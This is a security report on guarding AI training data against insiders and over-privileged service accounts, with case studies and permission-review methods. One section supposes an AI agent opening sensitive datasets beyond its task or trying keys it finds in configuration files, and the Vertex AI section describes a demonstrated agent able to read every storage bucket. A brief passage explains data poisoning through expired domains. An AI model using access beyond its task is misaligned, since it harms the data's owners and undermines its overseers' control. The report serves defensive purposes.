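# Protecting AI training data from insiders and over-privileged service accounts

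## Training data and the accounts that can read it

Training data is what an AI model learns from, including text scraped from the web, collections licensed from publishers, labels that people attach to examples, and answers that experts write to order. People and software have to read this data, often many times, before a model exists, so a developer cannot simply lock it away. Every reader needs valid credentials, and whoever can read a file can usually copy it. Protecting the data from insiders therefore means making copying harder and easier to notice while still allowing people and software to read it.

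Four controls provide most of the protection against insiders and over-privileged service accounts. Just-in-time access replaces standing access, which is always on, with permission that someone requests for a stated task and that expires automatically a short time later. An immutable audit log records accesses, and nobody can change or delete it undetected for as long as the organisation has to keep it. A behavioural baseline is a statistical description of an account's normal activity, which software uses to score new activity. Bulk export limits cap the amount of data that can leave its approved environment. Transfers above the cap need two-person approval, so they run only after a second authorised person agrees.

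The worked examples use an invented laboratory with 400 staff and 600 service accounts, which are identities that software uses instead of people. The laboratory holds a 60-terabyte web corpus, 4 terabytes of licensed data, and 40 gigabytes of expert-written examples for the last stages of training. The size of these datasets is a poor guide to their value. The web corpus is 1,500 times as large as the expert-written set, but a competitor could gather something close to it by crawling the web for long enough, while the expert-written set exists nowhere else. The expert-written set is also small enough to fit on a phone. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over five minutes, compared with about nine hours for the licensed data and five and a half days for the web corpus.

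### Credentials, roles and object storage

A credential is what an account presents to prove its identity, such as a password or a cryptographic key in a file. After checking the credential, a login system usually issues an access token, a string of characters that software attaches to each later request so that the account does not have to log in again. (These tokens are unrelated to the tokens of text that a language model processes.) An access token generally works for anyone who holds it until it expires. Some service accounts use keys with no expiry date.

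Administrators usually bundle permissions into roles, such as "data engineer", and every account in a role inherits its permissions. This saves a great deal of work compared with granting permissions to each account separately. However, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that a role can give its members access to more information than their jobs require. An account with this excess access is over-privileged.

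Most large datasets are kept in object storage, a service that stores files in named containers called buckets. To read a file, a program sends a request over the network with the file's name and the program's token. The service checks that the token is valid and that the account's role allows reading, but someone stealing the data can send the same request as a training job.

### From the crawler to the training cluster

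At the laboratory, a crawler downloads pages for the web corpus under its own service account and writes them to a bucket. Licensed data comes in through a transfer account, and someone on the partnerships team opens the delivery to check it against the contract. Experts type their examples into a web application, whose service account saves them. Once the data is stored, the backup software can read every bucket, and so can a handful of storage administrators, because they manage the permissions and repair what breaks.

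Next, a cleaning program must read every file to remove duplicates, spam and personal details. It runs on many machines at once under a single service account and writes a second, cleaned copy to a new bucket. Engineers open samples to check whether the filters work, and a permission that one of them got for an afternoon of debugging may still be active a year later. Labelling also gives access to annotators, some of them contractors, who judge or correct examples in a tool with its own service account.

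Tokenisation then splits the text into short pieces and replaces each piece with a number. Anyone with the tokeniser, which is often a public file, can turn the numbers back into text. English averages about four bytes of text per token, and software commonly uses four bytes to store each number, so the tokenised web corpus takes up roughly as much space as the original.

Finally, the training cluster, the group of machines that trains the model, reads the tokenised files under another service account. Researchers may not have permission to open those files themselves, but the jobs they submit read them with the cluster's permissions. NIST notes that when a program runs with higher privileges than the person who starts it, that person may indirectly gain privileges that nobody assigned. A researcher at the laboratory who cannot open the expert-written set could submit a "training job" that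 only copies it to another bucket.

By this point, much of the text exists in at least three versions (raw, cleaned and tokenised), plus backups and any samples people have saved, and a thief needs access to only the least protected copy.

### Three kinds of misuse behind one valid login

NIST's entry on logging privileged functions lists intentional and unintentional misuse by authorised users, and misuse by outsiders who have compromised an account. All three could happen at the laboratory. A malicious engineer might copy the expert-written set a week before leaving for a competitor. A careless one might put the same files in a storage bucket that is open to the internet because an outside collaborator needs a sample quickly. An outsider might trick an engineer into running malware and read the files through the engineer's own session.

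Firewalls and login checks do little to prevent any of this. A firewall filters traffic mainly by source and destination, and a login check confirms that a credential is genuine. Both employees pass because they are on the right network with genuine credentials. A request for a second factor, such as a code on a phone, can stop an outsider who has only a password. But it generally won't stop one who has stolen a live token, because the login has already happened, or one who is working through the engineer's laptop. After that, the storage service receives a read request from a valid account with a suitable role, and it doesn't check the request's purpose.

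The differences matter more once somebody investigates. A careless employee isn't hiding anything, so a warning at the moment of upload may be enough. A malicious employee may know the limits and stay under them. An outsider using someone else's account may not know what its owner normally does, and so may stand out more. The first response to the malicious employee and the outsider can still be the same. NIST has organisations disable the accounts of people who intend harm and of people "through whom adversaries will cause harm".

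### How service accounts differ from people

If each staff member has one account, three in five of the laboratory's identities belong to software. Many ordinary security measures are designed for a person at a keyboard and work poorly for those 600 software accounts.

Service accounts run unattended. NIST's examples of atypical account use include odd hours and odd locations, judged against the normal patterns of individuals. These signs are not much help in monitoring a cleaning job that runs day and night from one data centre. Data volume is not much help either, because the job reads 60 terabytes in an ordinary pass, and adding the whole expert-written set would raise that total by less than 0.1%.

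A service account has nobody to type in a code at a login prompt, so engineers often leave a long-lived key in a configuration file. Anyone who can read the file can then act as the account. One measure in the catalogue is to show users the time of their last login so that they can recognise one that wasn't theirs, but a data pipeline has no user to read that message.

Ownership is probably the most awkward difference between personal and service accounts. NIST tells organisations to align account management with staff departures and transfers. That covers an engineer's personal account when she resigns, but not the service accounts she set up. Her colleagues may not know what those accounts do, and nobody wants to disable one in case a training run depends on it, so the accounts stay active with all their permissions.

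Narrow permissions are practical for service accounts because a pipeline tends to do the same few things every time. In a January 2026 draft on securing predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify), NIST (2026) suggests giving each training pipeline its own unshared identity and restricting service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. It includes AI agents among the non-human identities that need such limits.

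The draft outlines one of several planned "overlays", which adapt the general catalogue to particular kinds of system, and it is still some way from being a standard. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027. The project's page, updated in October 2026, still describes the overlays as future work. The page is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order changed the government's term for AI.

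### Copying, altering and the 2025 joint guidance

Someone with write permission can alter training data as well as copy it, for instance by planting examples that teach the model a hidden behaviour. This is called data poisoning, and it requires different defences from copying. An altered file no longer matches its recorded cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the contents, so a routine comparison exposes the change. The comparison can't detect copying, which leaves the original file intact and causes no jobs to fail.

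An attacker does not always need to be an insider to alter training data. According to NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), an attacker can poison some web-scale datasets by buying expired domains that the datasets still point to, for roughly $1,000 and in some cases as little as $60. Copying a private dataset, the main subject from here on, usually requires an account with permission to read it.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) published that guidance in May 2025 with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The first three of its ten recommended practices (provenance tracking, integrity checks and digital signatures) deal mainly with the altering of data. Several of the others, including access controls, encryption, secure storage and secure deletion, help keep data confidential, so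 they are relevant to copying.

The agencies say little about access control. They advise organisations to classify data by sensitivity and apply encryption and access controls to match, and they refer readers to the NIST catalogue for more. They do not discuss who should have access or for how long. Encryption, which they also cover as a separate practice, does not protect data from accounts with excessive access, because an account with permission to read a file ordinarily gets the decrypted contents.

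NSA and its partners recommend a cryptographically signed database of where data came from, with an "immutable, append-only ledger of data changes", so that no single party can manipulate the data undetected. They also advise checking the database's certificate before each training run and aborting the run if the check fails. This is good protection against tampering, but the ledger records only changes, so it would not show that an engineer had read all 40 gigabytes of the expert-written set without editing it.

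The document mentions insider threats only once. The agencies write that whoever acquires data must secure it against insiders and malicious network activity from the moment of ingestion "to prevent unauthorized modification". A table of lifecycle stages lists monitoring for anomalous behaviour and data breaches but doesn't explain how to do either. The document doesn't cover service accounts, just-in-time access, user baselines, export limits or two-person approval.

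That fits the document's purpose. NSA and its partners wrote mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, and they examined the data supply chain, poisoned data and data drift (gradual change in the data a working system receives). Still, a laboratory that adopted all ten practices would be well defended against tampering but would have only general advice about the departing engineer.

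### The four controls in the NIST catalogue

The SP 800-53 catalogue covers more of the topic. In the table, a number in brackets marks an enhancement, which is an optional extension of a basic control.

| Control | Closest NIST entry | What it requires | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just-in-time access | AC-6, Least Privilege, with AC-2, Account Management | Only the access that a user or process needs for its tasks; approval, monitoring and review of accounts | How long an ordinary permission lasts |
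| Immutable audit logs | AU-9, Protection of Audit Information | Protection of logs from unauthorised access, change and deletion, with an alert on detection | Write-once storage and cryptographic protection, which are separate enhancements |
| Behavioural baselines | AC-2(12), Account Monitoring for Atypical Usage | Monitoring of accounts and reporting of atypical use | What counts as atypical |
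| Export limits with two-person approval | AC-3(2), Dual Authorization | Approval by two authorised people before a chosen action runs | Which actions need it, and any cap on volume |

NIST last published a full revision in 2020, and its August 2025 update, Release 5.2.0, changed none of these entries.

A control can be in the catalogue without being required. NIST also publishes low, moderate and high baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems of increasing sensitivity (unrelated to behavioural baselines). The independent index myctrl.tools lists monitoring for atypical usage in the high baseline only, and dual authorisation in none of the three. The 2025 update did not change the baselines, according to NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*.

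This matters for the AI overlays because the January draft assumes that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline. Such an organisation would have least privilege, but it would have the other two only if it chose to add them. The draft proposes automated monitoring of interactions with all datasets, which partly makes up for their absence. It also adds a control against exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data, but only for the deployment and maintenance of a model. NIST explains that exfiltration may do less damage during development and training, when ordinary IT methods may be able to prevent it.

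That assumption does not fit the invented laboratory, whose three datasets are all stored in readable form on the training side. It may fit a company that fine-tunes a model to predict equipment failures, which is one of the draft's two use cases. NIST plans a separate volume for AI developers.

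## How people and service accounts have exposed or taken AI data

NIST suggests that exfiltration may do less damage during development, but this is hard to check because few developers have publicly reported losing training data. The best-documented incidents involve a sharing link at Microsoft, a break-in at a company that sells training data, a default setting in Google's cloud, and two engineers who changed jobs. The thieves in the break-in may have taken private training data, but nobody has confirmed it. The other incidents mostly concern different material, but they involve the same kinds of credentials that protect datasets.

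### A sharing link at Microsoft

In July 2020, Microsoft AI researchers posted a link on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, so that anyone could download their open-source image-recognition models. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed string that Microsoft's Azure cloud service accepts in place of a login.

Whoever creates a SAS token decides which files it covers, what its holder can do with them and when it expires. People who wanted the models needed only to read one set of files, but this token gave full control of the whole storage account, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. Anyone with the link could overwrite or delete files as well as read them. Besides the models, the account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret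 keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

Wiz had a reason to publicise the problem because it sells cloud security software, including tools that find such tokens, but Microsoft (2023) confirmed that the token was too permissive and that outsiders could reach the backups. Microsoft said the exposed information belonged to two former employees and their workstations. Neither company mentions private training data.

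The original token was due to expire on 5 October 2021. It apparently did, but the next day somebody changed the expiry date to 6 October 2051. Azure recommends that these tokens last an hour or less. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled the token two days later, almost three years after the researchers first posted the link.

Wiz found the link while scanning the internet for badly configured storage. Microsoft's own scanner had also found it, but Microsoft had wrongly marked the finding as a false positive. A spokesperson later told the trade publication TechTarget that the company's investigation "did not identify any other unintended access" (*Microsoft AI researchers mistakenly expose 38 TB of data*). The strength of that assurance depends on the logs Microsoft checked, and its post gives no details of them. According to Wiz, Azure keeps only summary figures,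 for up to 93 days, unless administrators switch on detailed logging separately for each storage account.

Just-in-time access fits this case best, because a token that covered only the model files and lasted an hour would have exposed very little. Keeping the public files in their own storage account, as Wiz recommends, would also have worked. Some common checks would probably have missed the problem. The storage account was officially private, so an administrator looking for public buckets would have seen nothing wrong. Azure doesn't record the creation of this type of token, because the user's own computer generates it. A cap on outgoing data might not have helped much, since an account that hosts public downloads normally sends out a lot of data.

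An engineer at the invented laboratory could make the same mistake while sending 20 sample files to an outside collaborator. If the link covered the whole storage account, the collaborator and anyone else who found the link would also get the expert-written set.

### The break-in at Mercor

Mercor pays doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so its product is much like the laboratory's expert-written set. In late March 2026 a hacking group, TeamPCP, planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. Mercor was one of many companies using the library.

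The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) traces the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner, through which TeamPCP obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials. The group used those credentials to publish two poisoned versions of the library, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. On any machine that ran them, the code collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, which often belong to service accounts, and sent them to the attackers' server.

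Mercor has confirmed much less than the hackers have claimed. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's statement that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack, that it had acted promptly to contain the incident, and that outside investigators were examining it. Mercor didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the hackers' claims.

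Lapsus$, an extortion gang that security researchers believe was working with TeamPCP, made those claims and said it had taken as much as 4 terabytes. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' statements, breaks the total into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. It also reports that Mercor found the breach had exposed about 4 terabytes, but Nolan attributes the number only to Lapsus$, so it is safer to treat it as the gang's claim.

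None of those categories is obviously a customer's training set. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that customers' datasets and details of their secret projects may have leaked. Meta paused its work with Mercor within days, while OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects going.

Nolan writes that it wasn't clear how Lapsus$ got the data. The group probably used credentials that the poisoned library had harvested, but the public accounts don't establish this. If so, some program at Mercor probably had more access than it needed. Software that passes requests to an AI service needs a key for that service, but it is hard to see why it would also need access to the user database and the interview videos. Alternatively, the thieves may have combined several credentials, each with reasonable permissions.

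The length of the intrusion is unknown too. The poisoned library was available for less than an hour, but the stolen keys may have worked for much longer. Lapsus$ announced the theft on 30 March, three days after the date The Next Web gives for the poisoned release. Three days would have been plenty of time to copy 4 terabytes. The announcement seems to have been the first public sign of the theft, and Mercor hasn't said whether it already knew.

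Narrow permissions would have limited what each stolen key could open. Short-lived keys would have helped if they had expired before the thieves used them, though malware still running can often steal a new one. A cap on outgoing data looks more useful here than in the Microsoft case, because a company has little reason to send its user database and interview archive to an unfamiliar destination.

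### What stolen training data is worth

The data stolen from Mercor also had a publicly reported asking price, which is rare. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, reports that it was allegedly on sale for $1 million for nonexclusive use. Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so the asking price equaled about 16 hours of their pay. Kannegieter argues that if the stolen files include data from a substantial share of Mercor's projects, the contractors' work alone may have cost many times that price.

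That condition is very uncertain, and Kannegieter acknowledges that nobody outside knows how much annotated data leaked. The $1 million was also only an asking price. A buyer would have had to trust a criminal's description of the contents, and the seller could have sold the same files to others. According to the hackers, most of the data was interviews and identity documents, which are valuable to fraudsters but of less obvious use to an AI developer. The $1 million is therefore poor evidence of what a clean, labelled dataset would sell for.

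Kannegieter expects developers trying to catch up with the leading US companies, especially those in China, to seek out such data. He points to Anthropic's allegations that three Chinese companies made large-scale use of Claude's outputs to train models. The allegations are some evidence of motive, but collecting answers from a commercial service is different from buying stolen files, and he doesn't identify a buyer.

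For the invented laboratory, replacement cost is a better guide than resale price to how much protection a dataset deserves. The laboratory knows what it paid its experts, and a competitor that obtained the expert-written set could avoid much of that expense. The licensed data is different because its owners still sell it. The laboratory might lose its contracts with publishers over a leaked copy, even if no competitor trained on it.

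### A default service account at Google Cloud

In March 2026, researchers at Unit 42 showed how much a service account could reach with permissions the customer hadn't chosen. They were testing Vertex AI Agent Engine, a Google Cloud service that runs customers' AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses its own steps, such as which files to open or which commands to run. The test agent ran under a service account that Google creates and manages, and Google sets its default permissions.

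As Unit 42's *Double Agents* explains, that account could read every storage bucket in the customer's project, the area of Google Cloud where a customer keeps related data and services. Four of its permissions are enough to find and copy a dataset:

| Permission | What it allows |
| --- | --- |
| `storage.buckets.list` | Listing the buckets in the project |
| `storage.buckets.get` | Viewing a bucket's details |
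| `storage.objects.list` | Listing the files in a bucket |
| `storage.objects.get` | Reading the files |

None of these four lets the account change or delete a file. The same credentials also opened some of Google's own private software repositories. The agent's access token listed Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar among the services it could contact, but the account lacked the further permissions needed to read anything there.

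An agent normally needs far less access than this. Suppose a researcher at the laboratory sets one up, in the same project as the three datasets, to answer questions about the training cluster's manuals. The agent only needs to read the bucket with the manuals, but the default account that Unit 42 described would also let it read the web corpus, the licensed data and the expert-written set.

This was a demonstration, and Unit 42 doesn't report that anyone had used the permissions to steal a real customer's data, or say how long the default had been in place. After Unit 42 reported the problem, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It also advised customers to replace the default account with one of their own that has only the permissions the agent needs. Google told the researchers that separate controls prevented the account from altering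 the software images that other customers rely on.

Unit 42 says Google has since changed the process for deploying agents, so the original test code may no longer work. It doesn't say that Google reduced the default permissions. Customers who rely on them should therefore check what they currently allow.

Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells products for finding over-privileged agents and advertises several in the article. The "double agent" in the title is also a little dramatic, because the researchers built the malicious agent themselves. A real attacker would first have to get one into the customer's project or take over an agent already there. But the central finding doesn't depend much on trusting Unit 42, because the permissions appeared in Google's own documentation.

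The most direct remedy is to remove the excess permissions, and a behavioural baseline could provide some backup. An agent that opens the expert-written set after three months of reading only manuals is easy to spot, as long as the laboratory logs reads as well as changes.

### AI agents as holders of credentials

An AI agent can use its credentials in unpredictable ways even when nobody has tampered with it. An ordinary data-cleaning job with access to the expert-written set won't open it unless someone changes the job's code or settings. An agent with the same access might open the set because the files look useful for its task, or try a key it finds in a configuration file. This doesn't fit neatly into NIST's categories of misuse, since the employee who assigned the task may not have been careless and there may be no outsider involved.

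A laboratory that runs thousands of agent tasks therefore shouldn't rely on the model to avoid using a key. It can give each agent its own account with access only to the files for one task, and keep other keys where the agent can't get them.

### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

The best-documented case involving a person is Linwei Ding's, though he took designs and software information, not training data. Google hired him in 2019 as an engineer to work on software for the data centres that train and run its AI models. He used his own staff account, which gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the models. Prosecutors didn't need to show that this access was excessive, and much of it probably matched his job.

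According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer. The jury found that the trade secrets concerned Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. The department does not list training data among the trade secrets.

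In the later version of the charges, the U.S. Department of Justice counted more than 1,000 files copied over almost a year, an average of about three a day. Copying this slow would probably never have triggered a limit on bulk export, and it is also hard to detect with a behavioural baseline.

Google also had data loss prevention software, which inspects outgoing files for confidential material. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, published when the case began in March 2024, prosecutors alleged that Ding got past it by pasting text into Apple's Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them. They also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China, which would have misled any system that used badge records to locate him.

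Pasting would suit some kinds of training data better than others. At about 3,000 characters a page, the laboratory's expert-written set would fill more than 13 million pages, so nobody could take all of it this way. An engineer could still take several hundred of the best examples, or the instructions the experts followed, which might be enough for a competitor to commission a similar set.

Dark Reading's *Google Engineer Steals AI Trade Secrets for Chinese Companies* reports that Google's investigators asked Ding about an upload in December 2023, and he explained it away. They uncovered more only after he resigned on 26 December. The FBI found the earlier uploads when it searched his personal accounts, about 19 months after the first one. The December alert was correct, as the Microsoft scanner's had been, but in both cases the company initially accepted a harmless explanation.

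A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that intent, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing.

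The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the secrets to anyone. His lawyers described the files as personal notes to help him remember his work. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, the copying went undetected for a long time.

Just-in-time access might have reduced the number of documents Ding could open at once, but he could still have copied material whenever his work gave him a reason to read it. A strict export limit that treats any upload of work files to a personal account as an export, whatever its size, would fit the case best. The software would still have to recognise a PDF of pasted notes as a work file, so it may be simpler to block personal cloud accounts on machines that can read sensitive data.

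### xAI, Xuechen Li and the shortage of training data cases

xAI's case against Xuechen Li is less settled. The company, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued its former engineer in August 2025. As The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI* describes, Li was one of xAI's first 20 employees and had broad access to its most sensitive technology. xAI alleges that he copied confidential information about Grok to personal devices on 25 July 2025, days before he resigned to join OpenAI.

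xAI says that technology could be worth billions of dollars, but a company suing over a theft has an interest in a high figure. The allegation concerns Grok's technology in general and doesn't single out a training dataset.

A judge soon barred Li from discussing generative AI with anyone at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its confidential information in his possession had been deleted, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025). Courts issue early orders like this to prevent possible harm while a case continues, so the order doesn't establish that Li took anything. xAI also alleges that he admitted the theft.

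xAI sued OpenAI separately and lost twice, in February and June 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* explains that the judge saw OpenAI's questions about Li's past work as a routine part of hiring, not as an effort to induce theft. Those rulings concern OpenAI's conduct and leave open the question of what Li took.

If xAI's account is right, Li's copying was more like what happens in an ordinary departure than Ding's slow accumulation was. Reuters reports that Li had already accepted the new job and sold $7 million of xAI stock. Removing permissions he no longer used could have reduced what he could access, and an export limit might have stopped a large transfer to a personal device. Monitoring people more closely when they are about to leave could also help, although an employer may not know that someone has accepted another job.

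The closest court case to a theft of training data involves two companies that label data for AI developers. In April 2026, a federal judge in California ordered one company not to use, disclose or destroy confidential information and data it had allegedly obtained while interviewing and hiring the other's employee (Mealey's, *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms*, 2026). The order is preliminary and doesn't prove the allegation.

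Public cases in which a court has found that an employee stole training data seem to be very rare, even though AI companies are willing to sue. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers see trade secret suits as a powerful tool against competitors and former employees. Such findings may be rare partly because it is hard to prove what happened to the data. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes the difficulty of showing that a competitor has used stolen secrets inside an AI model. Stolen source code may be recognisable in a rival product, but a model trained on stolen examples may never reproduce them.

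### Thefts that nobody noticed

All of these cases became public because an outside company scanned the internet, a gang advertised its stolen files, or an employer investigated someone who had left. An engineer who copied the expert-written set to a phone, stayed in the job for another year and never mentioned it would not appear in any list of cases. The public record therefore doesn't show how common theft is, and it probably overrepresents careless people and thieves who want attention. It also doesn't show how often controls have stopped someone, since companies rarely announce a refused export.

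| Case | Credential | Duration | How it came to light | Was training data taken? | What the case cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Storage link with full control of an account | July 2020 to June 2023 | Wiz scanned the internet | No report of private training data | Whether strangers used the link without leaving a lasting record |
| Mercor | Probably keys harvested through LiteLLM | About 40 minutes for the poisoned library; unknown for the intrusion | Lapsus$ announced it | Possibly, but unconfirmed | Which permissions connected the first stolen key to the data |
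| Vertex AI | Default service account managed by Google | Demonstration only | Unit 42 tested the service | No | Whether an attacker has ever used the same permissions |
| Linwei Ding | His own staff account | About 11 months of uploads | Google noticed a later upload and investigated further after he resigned | No | How many more careful employees have done the same |
| Xuechen Li | His own staff account, according to xAI | One day, according to xAI | xAI sued the following month | Not specified | Whether xAI's allegations are true |

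## Removing excess permissions and granting access only when needed

In the Microsoft and Vertex AI cases, a credential gave access to much more than the work required. The laboratory can limit this kind of exposure by first removing permissions that nobody needs and then making the remaining ones temporary. Removal has to come first because an engineer who can still read the expert-written set through a group she joined three years ago will never need to request access through a just-in-time system.

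### How much access goes unused

Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, examined 789 open-source applications that run on AWS Lambda, an Amazon cloud service for running small pieces of code on demand. They worked out from the source code which permissions each application needed and compared these with those its developers had granted. Almost half (47.7%) had more than they needed. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. The median is a safer guide than the averages, which are in the hundreds because a few developers granted nearly everything, and which differ between the paper's introduction and results.

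Much of the excess came from wildcards, which are symbols that stand for "all". In 354 of the applications, developers put a wildcard where the name of a bucket or database should go. If such an application has permission to read files, it can read the files in every bucket in the account. Most developers also gave every function in an application the same set of permissions. Only 52 applications relied entirely on separate permissions for each function, and those had less excess.

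These were public projects on GitHub, so a company with its own security team may do better. But a laboratory's data pipelines are similar to these projects, since they are mostly small programs that read from one place and write to another.

A second study, *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding, Goel and colleagues, 2024), collected three months of logs for 11 roles that the researchers' colleagues at Amazon were using and had volunteered. The researchers' software then narrowed each role to fit the requests in its log, which removed 76% of the permitted actions on average and at least half in every role. The sample is small, but the roles belonged to people at a company that runs a cloud platform, who presumably understand its permissions better than most.

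Security vendors publish more dramatic figures. According to Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, identities use only 1% of the permissions they hold. An earlier edition (Microsoft, 2021) drew on risk assessments at more than 150 organisations and found that over 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. Sonrai Security makes a similar claim in *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used*. Both companies sell security software, and organisations that ask for a risk assessment may have worse problems than average.

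The percentages are also a poor measure of risk to data. Microsoft counts more than 40,000 permissions across the main cloud platforms, so a single administrator role can add thousands of unused ones, most of them unrelated to reading files. A more useful measure for the laboratory is the number of people and service accounts that can read the expert-written set but never do.

### Carrying out a permission review

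The laboratory should begin with the expert-written set, which is the hardest to replace, and list every identity that can read it. The bucket's own permission list might name two groups and a few service accounts, but groups can contain other groups, and a role held for a whole project usually applies to every bucket in it. After expanding the groups and counting inherited roles, the laboratory finds that 120 of its 400 staff can read the set.

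Some routes to the data, such as signed links, don't appear in a list of roles. If administrators suspect that old links exist, they can disable them all by replacing the key that signed them. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer finds buckets and roles that an organisation has shared with outsiders.

Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes how a person who can act as one service account may be able to use it to act as a second, and then a third, moving from project to project. The list therefore has to include anyone at the start of such a chain. It should also include the researchers who can submit training jobs, because those jobs read files with the cluster's permissions. The laboratory then repeats this process for the cleaned, tokenised and backup copies.

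The next step is to compare the permissions with what people and software have used. Google Cloud's recommender does this for the previous 90 days and suggests replacing a role with a smaller one or removing it. AWS records when each identity last used a service, going back at least 400 days.

Neither tool helps much unless it covers reads of individual files. In Amazon's storage service, reading a file is a "data event", and AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* warns that policies generated from past activity leave data events out. An exchange on AWS's question-and-answer site, *In the user information of IAM in last accessed information*, quotes documentation with the same exclusion for last-accessed records. A laboratory that uses AWS would need to log file reads separately for several months before the review. Suppose the invented laboratory has kept these logs and finds that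 35 of the 120 staff opened the expert-written set in the past 90 days.

The laboratory must then name an owner for each service account. The owner should be a current employee who can explain what the account does, with a team as a fallback, and the laboratory should transfer the account whenever that person leaves or changes jobs. Many accounts may have no purpose. According to Microsoft's vendor report, more than 80% of software identities are inactive, which would be over 480 of the laboratory's 600. If nobody claims an account, disabling it for a few weeks is safer than deleting it, because an administrator can restore it quickly if a job fails.

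Accounts that several pipelines share need splitting before anyone can trim them. A shared account has to hold the permissions of every job that uses it, so none of them looks excessive. The laboratory can give each stage its own account:

| Account | Reads | Writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web crawler | No stored data | Raw web corpus |
| Web cleaning | Raw web corpus | Cleaned web corpus |
| Web tokenising | Cleaned web corpus | Tokenised web corpus |
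| Main training | Tokenised web corpus and licensed data | Saved copies of the model |
| Late-stage training | Tokenised expert-written set and the saved model | Saved copies of the model |

The licensed and expert-written sets need their own cleaning and tokenising accounts. A thief who steals the web-cleaning key then gets a large web corpus but can't open the other two datasets. Separate accounts also make monitoring easier, because any attempt by the web-cleaning account to open the expert-written set is a clear sign of trouble.

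Finally, the laboratory removes the remaining excess permissions. Google Cloud ranks public access to storage buckets as the most urgent to remove, followed by its very broad Owner, Editor and Viewer roles. An administrator has to accept each of its recommendations before it takes effect. The laboratory should tell the 85 staff who haven't opened the expert-written set that they are about to lose access, and let them object. If five have a good reason to keep it, 40 people will still have access.

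New projects and new staff will soon create excess permissions again. AWS's *SEC03-BP04 Reduce permissions continuously* therefore recommends continuously evaluating the permissions of machine identities as well as people.

### What a usage review misses

A usage review can remove permissions that are needed only rarely, because it relies on past use to predict future need. Suppose a service account spends one day each January counting a publisher's documents, as the laboratory's contract with the publisher requires. A review of 90 days of use, done at a random time of year, has about a one-in-four chance of including that day. If it doesn't, the permission looks unused and the laboratory removes it. The job then fails the following January, when nobody remembers the change.

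Google Cloud acknowledges this problem, giving holidays and rarely run scheduled jobs as examples. It uses machine learning to predict which unused permissions an account is likely to need again. The predictions should prevent some failures, but they also leave accounts with permissions they may never use.

D'Antoni and colleagues measured the risk of reviewing too little history. When they narrowed roles using only the first half of each log, the new policies still allowed every request in the full log. When they used only the first tenth, one role's new policy would have allowed just 62% of its requests. Some roles created storage or wrote data at first and moved or deleted it later. A training pipeline's activity also changes as it goes from cleaning data to training, so a review should cover at least one complete run.

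People use their permissions less predictably than pipelines do. *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (Sanders and Yue, 2019) studied 4.7 million logged events from 38 users at a software company over 16 months. The average active user performed about 66 kinds of action in the first month and 168 over the whole period. The group of users changed over time, so the two averages aren't perfectly comparable, but a review of one month would clearly have missed much of what people went on to do. The study left out software accounts because they behaved so consistently that their permissions were easy to trim using logs.

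Another problem is that Google Cloud's recommender does not cover roles with conditions attached, access lists on individual resources, or the separate permissions in Kubernetes, a system many organisations use to manage clusters of machines. A researcher might therefore appear to have little access through the cloud account while having broad access through the training cluster.

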